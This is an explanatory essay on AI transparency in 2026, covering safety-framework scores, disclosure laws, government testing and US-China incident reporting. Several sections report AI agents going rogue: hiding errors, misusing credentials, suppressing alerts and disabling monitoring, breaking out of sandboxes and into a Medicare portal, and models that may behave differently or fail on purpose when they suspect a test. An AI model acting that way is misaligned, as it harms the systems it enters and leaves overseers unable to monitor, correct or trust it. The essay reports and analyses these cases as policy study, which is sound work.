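At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept this promise. Six others, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu, had published no framework.

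The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework got 0 per cent if it didn't mention the matter and 100 per cent if it dealt with it in exemplary detail. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than one that it "may" do it. If s_ij is company i's score on criterion j and w_j is the criterion's weight, the company's overall score is

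S_i = Σ_j w_j s_ij.

Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Cohere, in last place, 8. The median was 18. These numbers look terrible partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion:

Σ_j w_j max_i s_ij = 54 per cent.

Most companies could therefore promise far more than they do without devising anything new. But promises are easy to make, and a company whose models aren't very dangerous may make generous ones because it doesn't expect to have to keep them.

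The scores on disclosure vary widely even among the leading developers.

| Promise | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share test results | 77% | 64% | 43% |
| Publish risk assessments | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Explain who makes safety decisions | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Share information with governments and other companies | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Let outside evaluators report without interference | 0% | 0% | 0% |

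OpenAI promised a lot to the public but hardly anything specific to governments. All twelve companies scored zero on the last criterion, so any of them could stop an outside tester from publishing an unwelcome result without breaking its own framework.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August the wording had weakened to "may notify". Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it published its reasons, so readers could challenge them.

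The study covers what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careless company with a detailed document would score better than a careful one with a vague document. xAI got 75 per cent for promising to publish risk assessments, yet it had released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. SaferAI also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third.

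### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies have disclosed. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover how the company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that it fell to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

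The fall exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index, says on its page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that it added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the remaining eleven average about 45. That is still a drop of 13 points, and finding out how much of it comes from the harder indicators would require rescoring the old disclosures by the new rules.

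Taking part in the index also affects a company's score. For the 2025 edition, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek (Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025)). While preparing their reports for the 2024 edition, developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A company that doesn't take part misses this chance to gain points, although not taking part is arguably a lack of transparency too.

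A point shows that a company disclosed something but doesn't establish that the disclosure was true. A high score is also weak evidence about catastrophic risk, since IBM earned one without building frontier models. The 2025 edition covers models that are now several generations old, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

### Compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code

California's SB 53 turned part of these voluntary promises into law in January 2026 by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, and OpenAI published its "Frontier Governance Framework" in May. Both companies also kept their older voluntary frameworks. Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's voluntary framework to be more comprehensive than its compliance framework, which fits the worry that companies will promise less when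 their promises are legally enforceable.

Most of the public checking has come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In February it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that the company's own framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the watchdog had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous", and ambiguity gives a company a lot of freedom when it interprets its own rules.

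The second accusation is easier to check. In its May framework, OpenAI committed to placing every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company's safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI instead assessed the models under its older framework, which according to the Midas Project doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law. It may have assigned the tiers internally, but readers of the reports can't tell. Loss of control was the danger they had most reason to ask about after the Hugging Face attack.

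This check is possible only because both documents are public, and it can't show whether the safeguards work. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for requiring companies to disclose their intentions without anyone verifying that they comply. Companies' reports to the state are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to check compliance.

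There is no public sign yet of a fine under SB 53. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the title of the complaint cited the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the unfair-competition law, while SB 53 allows a maximum of $1 million, though the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices. The California Department of Justice said in September that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), so more cases may follow.

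Outsiders know even less about compliance with the EU Code of Practice, because most of the reporting goes only to the AI Office. Mistral, for example, signed the Code and so must submit a framework to the office, although it never published the one it promised in Seoul. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August, so the lack of announced penalties after four months is little evidence of how well companies are complying.

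### OpenAI's incident reports

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. The record is one of the most detailed any developer has given of its own failures, and includes information that no law on model releases would have produced. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes six cases from September in which unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials, moved files online or communicated between test environments that should have been separate.

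OpenAI began these regular reports after outside researchers exposed an incident it had kept to itself. On 4 September, the researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. On 5 September, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the incident.

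Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The explanation is plausible, and it shows how a company can leave things out without meaning to deceive anyone. If researchers see an incident as one more example of a known fault, they may think one published example is enough, though the owner of the website would disagree.

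On 17 September OpenAI published the six cases that Kanchwala describes. Forlini (2026) identifies them as the first under OpenAI's new disclosure framework (*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Most of the 19 incidents known by mid-October had happened in May or June. Those that OpenAI disclosed in September or October became public about 11 to 24 weeks after they happened.

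Part of that time passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they occurred. Ten days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that further cases would be no more severe than those already public, as *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports. The two statements are compatible, since the Hugging Face attack was already public, but anyone reassured by Altman might have been surprised to learn of two critical incidents.

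The best evidence on completeness comes from California's investigation of OpenAI. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by then. If both figures cover the same kind of incident, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of them to the public.

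The incident counts may not cover the same kind of event. The missing cases could be trivial or near-duplicates, or OpenAI could still have been investigating them. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

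Even 80 is probably too low, because a company can't report an incident that its monitoring missed. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. People most need to hear about the agents best able to evade monitoring, but incidents involving those agents are also the easiest for a company to miss.

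A count of incidents also doesn't show what caused them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the possible causes into three groups: faults in the system, such as dangerous training data; its circumstances, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and errors of reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. But public materials often contain so little information that they are hard to grade or interpret, according to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluator METR.

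METR's collection also shows why the number of known incidents is a poor way to rank companies. Of the 24 incidents METR took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference is much more likely to reflect how much Anthropic had published than how badly its models behaved.

### What governments keep back

The US government has not been very open about its own testing. Outsiders still can't see the risk assessment behind the June order against Fable, although CAISI and AISI published their results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 within a week of its release.

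CAISI has some good reasons to be cautious about what it publishes. Detailed findings can help attackers, and a company embarrassed by a result could refuse CAISI access to its next model, because American developers take part voluntarily. These reasons applied much less to Kimi K3, because Moonshot was about to publish the weights anyway and had given CAISI no special access that it could withdraw.

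These reasons don't justify complete silence. AISI also depends on goodwill, yet it published success rates and costs for its tests of OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra and admitted its own setup error. CAISI could do the same for at least some American models. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported in July that technology companies and policy groups were worried about the US government's secrecy, and that poor coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies made the problem likely to persist. If more testing moves to the NSA, the public will probably see less of it.

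*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that governments increasingly regulate AI transparency but seldom practise it themselves. It assessed 135 countries using more than 68,000 pieces of data on their policies, collected by researchers around the world. Of those countries, 126 have committed to responsible AI, but fewer than one in five disclose their government's own use of AI.

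One foreword to the index instead describes this last finding as the share of countries that *require* such disclosure. But a government may publish a list of its systems without a law requiring it, or pass such a law and ignore it. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases where countries had active AI frameworks.

The index mostly covers ordinary government uses of AI, such as in public services, and its data end in September 2025. It can't show whether a country's security agencies are candid about frontier models. But a government that won't tell citizens which software helps decide their benefits is unlikely to be more open about classified cyber tests.

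### Models that suspect a test

An accurate test report from a company or government can still give the wrong impression if the model behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

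Suppose a model suspects a test in a share q of runs. It misbehaves at a rate b when suspicious and u when not, so the tester observes

r = qb + (1 − q)u.

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Suppose the model was also suspicious in 96 per cent of these scenarios, although that figure comes from a different test. The tester would then see the same 3.1 per cent whether or not suspicion affected the model's behaviour. If suspicion made no difference, the model would misbehave 3.1 per cent of the time in real work as well. If it always behaved well when suspicious, its rate of misbehaviour when not suspicious would be 3.1/0.04, or about 78 per cent.

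Tests could also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that thinks nothing is real might break rules that it would respect in a customer's system. The suspicion may often have had no effect, since a model can consider the possibility that a situation is fake without believing it. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

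Running more tests reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If the model suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, 1,000 runs would include about 40 in which it suspected nothing. Even if it behaved well in all 40, it could still misbehave in as many as 7 per cent of cases where it suspects nothing. Those 40 runs might also be unusual in other ways, such as giving the model less reason to misbehave.

Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model could suspect one without writing it down. This evidence is getting weaker too. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than before.

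A model's suspicion that it is being tested is less of a problem for tests of ability, at least when the model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated network, so it has that ability whether or not it suspected a test. A failure is harder to interpret, because a suspicious model might fail on purpose. For learning how a model behaves, records from ordinary work are becoming more valuable relative to tests, so gaps in companies' incident reports matter more.

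### Confidential and public reports compared

In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Partnership on AI examined what 13 developers had published about the effects of their models and found uneven progress. It warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure.

A confidential report can be more complete than a public one, since the company can include details that would help a thief or a competitor. The figure of 80 incidents came from an investigation that used subpoenas, and the public learned it only because the state sued. But if the state's account is right, even subpoenas did not produce the details within seven weeks. An official who receives a misleading report may have nothing to compare it with. By contrast, people with no official role check public claims, as when researchers reconstructed the wiki pages and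 the Midas Project noticed the missing risk tiers.

Mandatory confidential reporting ought to be much faster than voluntary publication, since California's deadline is 15 days and OpenAI often took months to publish. But the deadline helps only with incidents the law covers, and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said American transparency laws wouldn't cover events like the one on the wiki. Public exposure can also work quickly, since OpenAI published its first six cases under the new framework 13 days after the researchers' report.

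Public reports have more severe consequences for the company, which is both a strength and a weakness. Bonta's complaint used OpenAI's own disclosures about disabled monitoring as evidence against it. He would have had less evidence against a competitor that had the same problems but published nothing. If only candid companies are sued, others will learn not to disclose their problems.

One solution is to make every large developer report the same things. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That may well be part of the motive, but a common reporting duty would also stop companies from gaining an advantage by staying silent.

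Governments could also get more complete disclosures by reducing the penalties for reporting mistakes. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar system for AI would probably reveal more near-misses. It would be less suitable for incidents with a victim, who needs to know quickly exactly which system the agent entered. For example, Australia would not have learned from a confidential report to a Californian office that an agent had broken into its Medicare portal.

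## Are national rules growing apart?

As the Medicare breach showed, a developer can satisfy every official it answers to without informing the people affected. How often this happens depends on how compatible different countries' rules are. The table compares four regimes that matter to nearly every frontier developer. The Chinese entries on exports describe the October 2026 draft.

| | United States (federal) | China | European Union | California |
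|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | A public AI service in China; for exports, 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need $500 million in revenue |
| Who is told | The NSA and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Commerce | The Commission's AI Office | The public; the state's emergency office for incidents |
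| Does the public learn of it? | No duty to publish | Only that a service has filed | Training summary and limited risk summaries | Framework and model reports, with redactions |
| Can officials stop a release? | Not under the June order, but an export-control letter can | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| Open weights | Reportedly unrestricted after release | Licence by a simplified procedure | Full duties if the model poses systemic risk | Same duties as closed models |
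| API access | Foreign use treated as an export in June 2026 | Outside export controls | Same duties as open weights | Same duties as open weights |

Governments differ in whether they publish their rules and whether they publish what companies report under them. China's draft gives exact numbers, so a developer can work out in advance most of how the rules would apply to it, while an American developer can't see the threshold that applies to it. Neither national government makes developers tell the public what their models can do. The EU publishes its rules but keeps most of the reports confidential. Of the four, only California treats the public as the main audience for what companies report.

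### One model, two developers

Suppose a company trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company earns more than $500 million a year, publishes the weights on Hugging Face and sells API access worldwide. First assume that the company is Chinese.

If training takes 100 days at a steady pace, the run passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP on day 5 and California's on day 50. A developer that plans to offer the model in Europe must therefore notify the Commission by day 19, or earlier if it knew in advance how large the run would be. None of the other three regimes requires notice at this stage. If the developer trains in an overseas data centre with advanced US chips, its American supplier may need a licence.

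The model meets two of China's three export tests, those on compute and parameters, so its result on the third, ranking, doesn't matter. The interim rules require the company to register before publishing the weights. The draft would require a licence, which the ministry has promised to grant almost immediately. The company must also file with the Cyberspace Administration if it runs a public chatbot in China.

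The US government has no rule against the release. The voluntary framework does not restrict open models, and the Entity List would not stop Americans from downloading the weights.

The company has more to do in Europe. The Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, even if the model is free. The company must appoint a representative in the EU, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires a published safety framework, a report on the new model and notice of critical incidents. These duties aren't limited to American companies, but the state would struggle to collect a $1 million fine from a company with no assets there.

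If an American company published the same model, China's export rules would no longer apply, because no technology would leave China. The European and Californian duties would stay the same. The federal government could ask to see the model before publication, and the Commerce Department could try to block the upload with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. No court has decided whether the department may stop a company from publishing weights. Once the weights are public, the usual exclusion for published technology applies.

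| | Chinese developer | American developer |
|---|---|---|
| China, publishing the weights | Registered now; licensed under the draft | Free |
| China, API for foreign users | Free | Free |
| United States, publishing the weights | Free | Free, unless Commerce intervenes first |
| United States, API for foreign users | Free | Free, or licensed if Commerce sends a letter |
| European Union, either route | Reportable | Reportable |
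| California, either route | Reportable | Reportable |

In the United States and China, the rules for a model depend on who developed it and how it reaches its users, while in Europe and California they depend on neither. A government can use export controls only on developers within its reach, because these controls apply to what leaves the country. Market rules treat Chinese and American models alike, since they cover any model that enters the market.

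The result is sensitive to the assumed compute. A more typical Chinese design might use 80 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token and train on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, C ≈ 6ND, that takes

6 × (8 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Such a model would fall outside SB 53, although it has the same number of parameters. It would still count as a systemic risk in Europe and need a Chinese export licence because of its size.

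### What the regimes have in common

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required companies to report larger training runs to the federal government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York kept the number in their laws, and it then appeared in China's draft. A developer can therefore do one calculation for several governments, but the consequences differ greatly. California requires a company that passes the threshold to publish documents, while China's draft would require it to seek permission.

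Washington and Beijing have also both turned to export controls, mainly in fields where each leads. The United States leads in chips and restricts their sale to China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also said Chinese companies were ordering few of them. China's catalogue restricts its battery technology, and the October draft would add solar power.

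The two governments apply this shared tool to models in opposite ways. At the margin, American rules make API access the riskier route for a developer, while Chinese rules make it the easier one. Companies in both countries have other reasons for their choices, so the effect may be small, but it pushes each industry away from its current practice.

Testing methods have become more similar among American allies. AISI and CAISI ran the same tests on Kimi K3, and an international network of government institutes, including those of Japan, Singapore and the EU, has run joint exercises since 2024. China isn't a member. Its pre-launch assessments mostly check for forbidden text, so their results can't be compared with those of the institutes' cyber tests.

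Bessent wants to narrow that gap. In a speech on 10 November, he said that talks with China would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China did not mention the subject in its public summary of the talks.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent*. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

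Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later. By 26 September both governments had announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and open a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

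*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement used "AI" throughout. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use its term. The name has no practical effect, but the two sides evidently left the meeting with different ideas of what they had agreed about it.

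More seriously, neither government has defined what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

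Suppose an American company's agent escapes during training and breaks into a Chinese electricity company. Chinese defenders see an intrusion from American computers and don't know whether a spy agency, a criminal or a faulty agent is responsible. A prompt message from Washington through the channel could stop them from retaliating.

But a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message, so Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it. A warning is most convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker would be unlikely to expose a successful operation. Such a warning is also the most damaging to the sender, since it reveals that an American laboratory lost control of a model, roughly what the model can do, and which system it entered.

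The American government would also have to learn of the accident before it could use an AI hotline. OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach. Washington and Moscow used their hotline to discuss weapons they controlled themselves, but companies run the AI agents and keep the logs, so the speed of a warning would depend on how quickly the company involved detected the accident.

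The Cold War precedent suggests that agreeing on definitions may take time. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 on which nuclear accidents each would report immediately. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, expects cooperation on AI to begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, and thinks distrust could hold back even those.

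Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. In a CNBC interview afterwards, Bessent emphasised that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, which extends an earlier understanding that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons. AsiaOne reports that in the same interview he called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

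### Reporting across more than two countries

A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. The rules for nuclear accidents again offer a model. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, countries adopted a convention that requires a government to notify any state that could be seriously affected by a release of radiation, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Because the duty depends on where the harm might spread, a country can get a warning without hosting a reactor or having any agreement with its neighbour.

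No such treaty exists for AI. The nearest thing to a common reporting scheme came out of the G7's Hiroshima process and was launched in February 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Companies answer one questionnaire on how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. This saves them from writing a different document for each government, but taking part is voluntary. The questionnaire also covers only a company's general practices, so OpenAI could have answered it fully without disclosing a particular break-in.

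The mandatory schemes are national or regional, and reports go to each scheme's own officials. California, New York and the EU don't require a developer to warn a foreign victim's government. Australia's plan to make companies report incidents as a condition of doing business there would fill this gap for Australia. If many countries do the same, a company whose agent entered servers in 20 countries might have to meet 20 deadlines while still working out what had happened. A common form and a duty to forward reports would mean less work for everyone, but governments would have to agree on both.

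The American government has so far refused to support that kind of agreement. In February, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, urged other countries to reject global governance of AI, arguing that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in September, he again wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports. In Shenzhen, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle the technology, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026).

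Xi used the same occasion to call for the two countries to address AI's security risks together, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Xi was asking for coordination between two governments, and Trump had already agreed to some. Washington objects to a body that could overrule it, so the disagreement is less sharp than it sounds.

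As an alternative to global rules, Kratsios presented the American AI Exports Program, under which countries buy a package of American technology, keep sensitive data at home and have their leading AI companies included in the package. He also announced that the US standards agency would help develop common standards for AI agents. If enough countries bought the package, their systems would share American standards without a treaty. The order against Fable four months later made the offer less attractive, because foreign buyers saw that Washington could interrupt the service.

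Governments' public positions on frontier AI have moved apart since 2023, while their legal powers have become more similar. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in November 2023, but at the Paris summit in February 2025 the United States declined to sign a broader statement that China supported. As of 2023, neither American nor European authorities had ever stopped the release of a frontier model. By late 2026 both had the power to do so, and China had proposed its own licensing system. The main governments increasingly agree that the state should be able to block a release, but they are diverging on whether anyone outside the state should be told the reasons.

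### How companies handle conflicting rules

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way European rules spread abroad. A company that sells in Europe often follows European rules everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more than making one. The effect is weak where a company can easily separate its markets.

Public disclosure is almost impossible to confine to one country. Once a developer publishes a safety framework for California, anyone in Paris or Canberra can read it. Confidential reports help only the governments that receive them, so an official in Sacramento can't use the copy held by the EU's AI Office. A single strict publication law can therefore inform people everywhere, while each government that relies on confidential reporting needs its own law. Countries with little influence are less able to get those reports, so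 they lose the most when rules move from publication towards confidential reporting.

Companies don't always apply their strictest promises everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, keep their voluntary frameworks separate from the ones they wrote to comply with the law. The clearest case of one country's rule applying worldwide was involuntary. The June order against foreign users led Anthropic to switch Fable off for Americans too.

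A company that can separate its markets may withhold a product from one of them. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, blaming the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2 withheld rights to those models from people and companies based in the EU. The same exclusion covered all of Llama 4 the following year, because every model in that family was multimodal. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with the models.

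A licence that excludes Europe does little to keep a model out if people elsewhere can download the weights and pass them on, but it can change who is responsible for the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the European market and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, the second company takes on the developer's duties, including documenting a training run it had no part in.

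Most other examples are delays. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months after most of the world, once it had answered questions from the Irish data protection authority. Apple postponed its AI features for European iPhones from 2024 to spring 2025 and blamed competition law. Meta's dispute was mainly about using Europeans' posts as training data. None of these companies withheld a product to avoid disclosing a model's risks, so the cases are poor evidence that a disclosure law drives models away. Writing a report usually costs much less than changing a product or its training data.

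DeepSeek responded differently when Italy's data protection authority asked in January 2025 what personal data it collected. The company said that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order applied to DeepSeek's own service, so Italians could still download R1 or use it through another host. The Chinese developer in the example above could likewise claim that California's reporting duties don't apply to it, and the state would have few ways to respond unless the company wanted American customers or investors.

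American companies avoid much of China's regulation by not offering their models there. OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. As long as neither market is open to the other country's closed models, American and Chinese rules can differ widely without forcing many companies to choose between them. Conflicts between the rules are more likely to affect third countries, where both American and Chinese companies sell.

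### Forecasts and scenarios

Forecasters have published many probabilities for when AI will reach particular abilities, but very few for what companies will have to disclose about it. Most existing predictions about disclosure are informal. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that a US-China notification mechanism would set a precedent that other countries might follow, but he gave no probability. His prediction is plausible for close allies, which already share intelligence. Countries with no frontier developer have no incidents of their own to report in exchange, so others would have less reason to notify them.

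The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, six months after his transparency proposal with Dean Ball. In the story, a leading American laboratory keeps its strongest systems internal and uses them to speed up its research. Senior officials know some of this and Chinese spies know much of it, but the public sees only weaker models released months later. In October 2027, a whistleblower gives the press a memo showing that the newest system is misaligned. The government then joins the company on an oversight committee, which has to decide whether to keep using the system.

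The scenario has two endings, one catastrophic and one in which the committee slows down and brings in outside researchers, and it doesn't give a probability for either. In both, the public learns the truth from a leak, and no reporting law plays a part. That assumption looked reasonable when the scenario was written, before SB 53 or the European duties existed, and events in 2026 have partly confirmed it. Outside researchers exposed OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, and a lawsuit revealed that the company had counted more than 80 losses of control. But in the scenario, Washington also learns about the most capable systems through its friendly relations with one company. The real government had by then taken a model off the market, delayed another and asked for incident reports, so it now depends less on a developer's goodwill than the scenario predicted, though the public is not much better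 informed.
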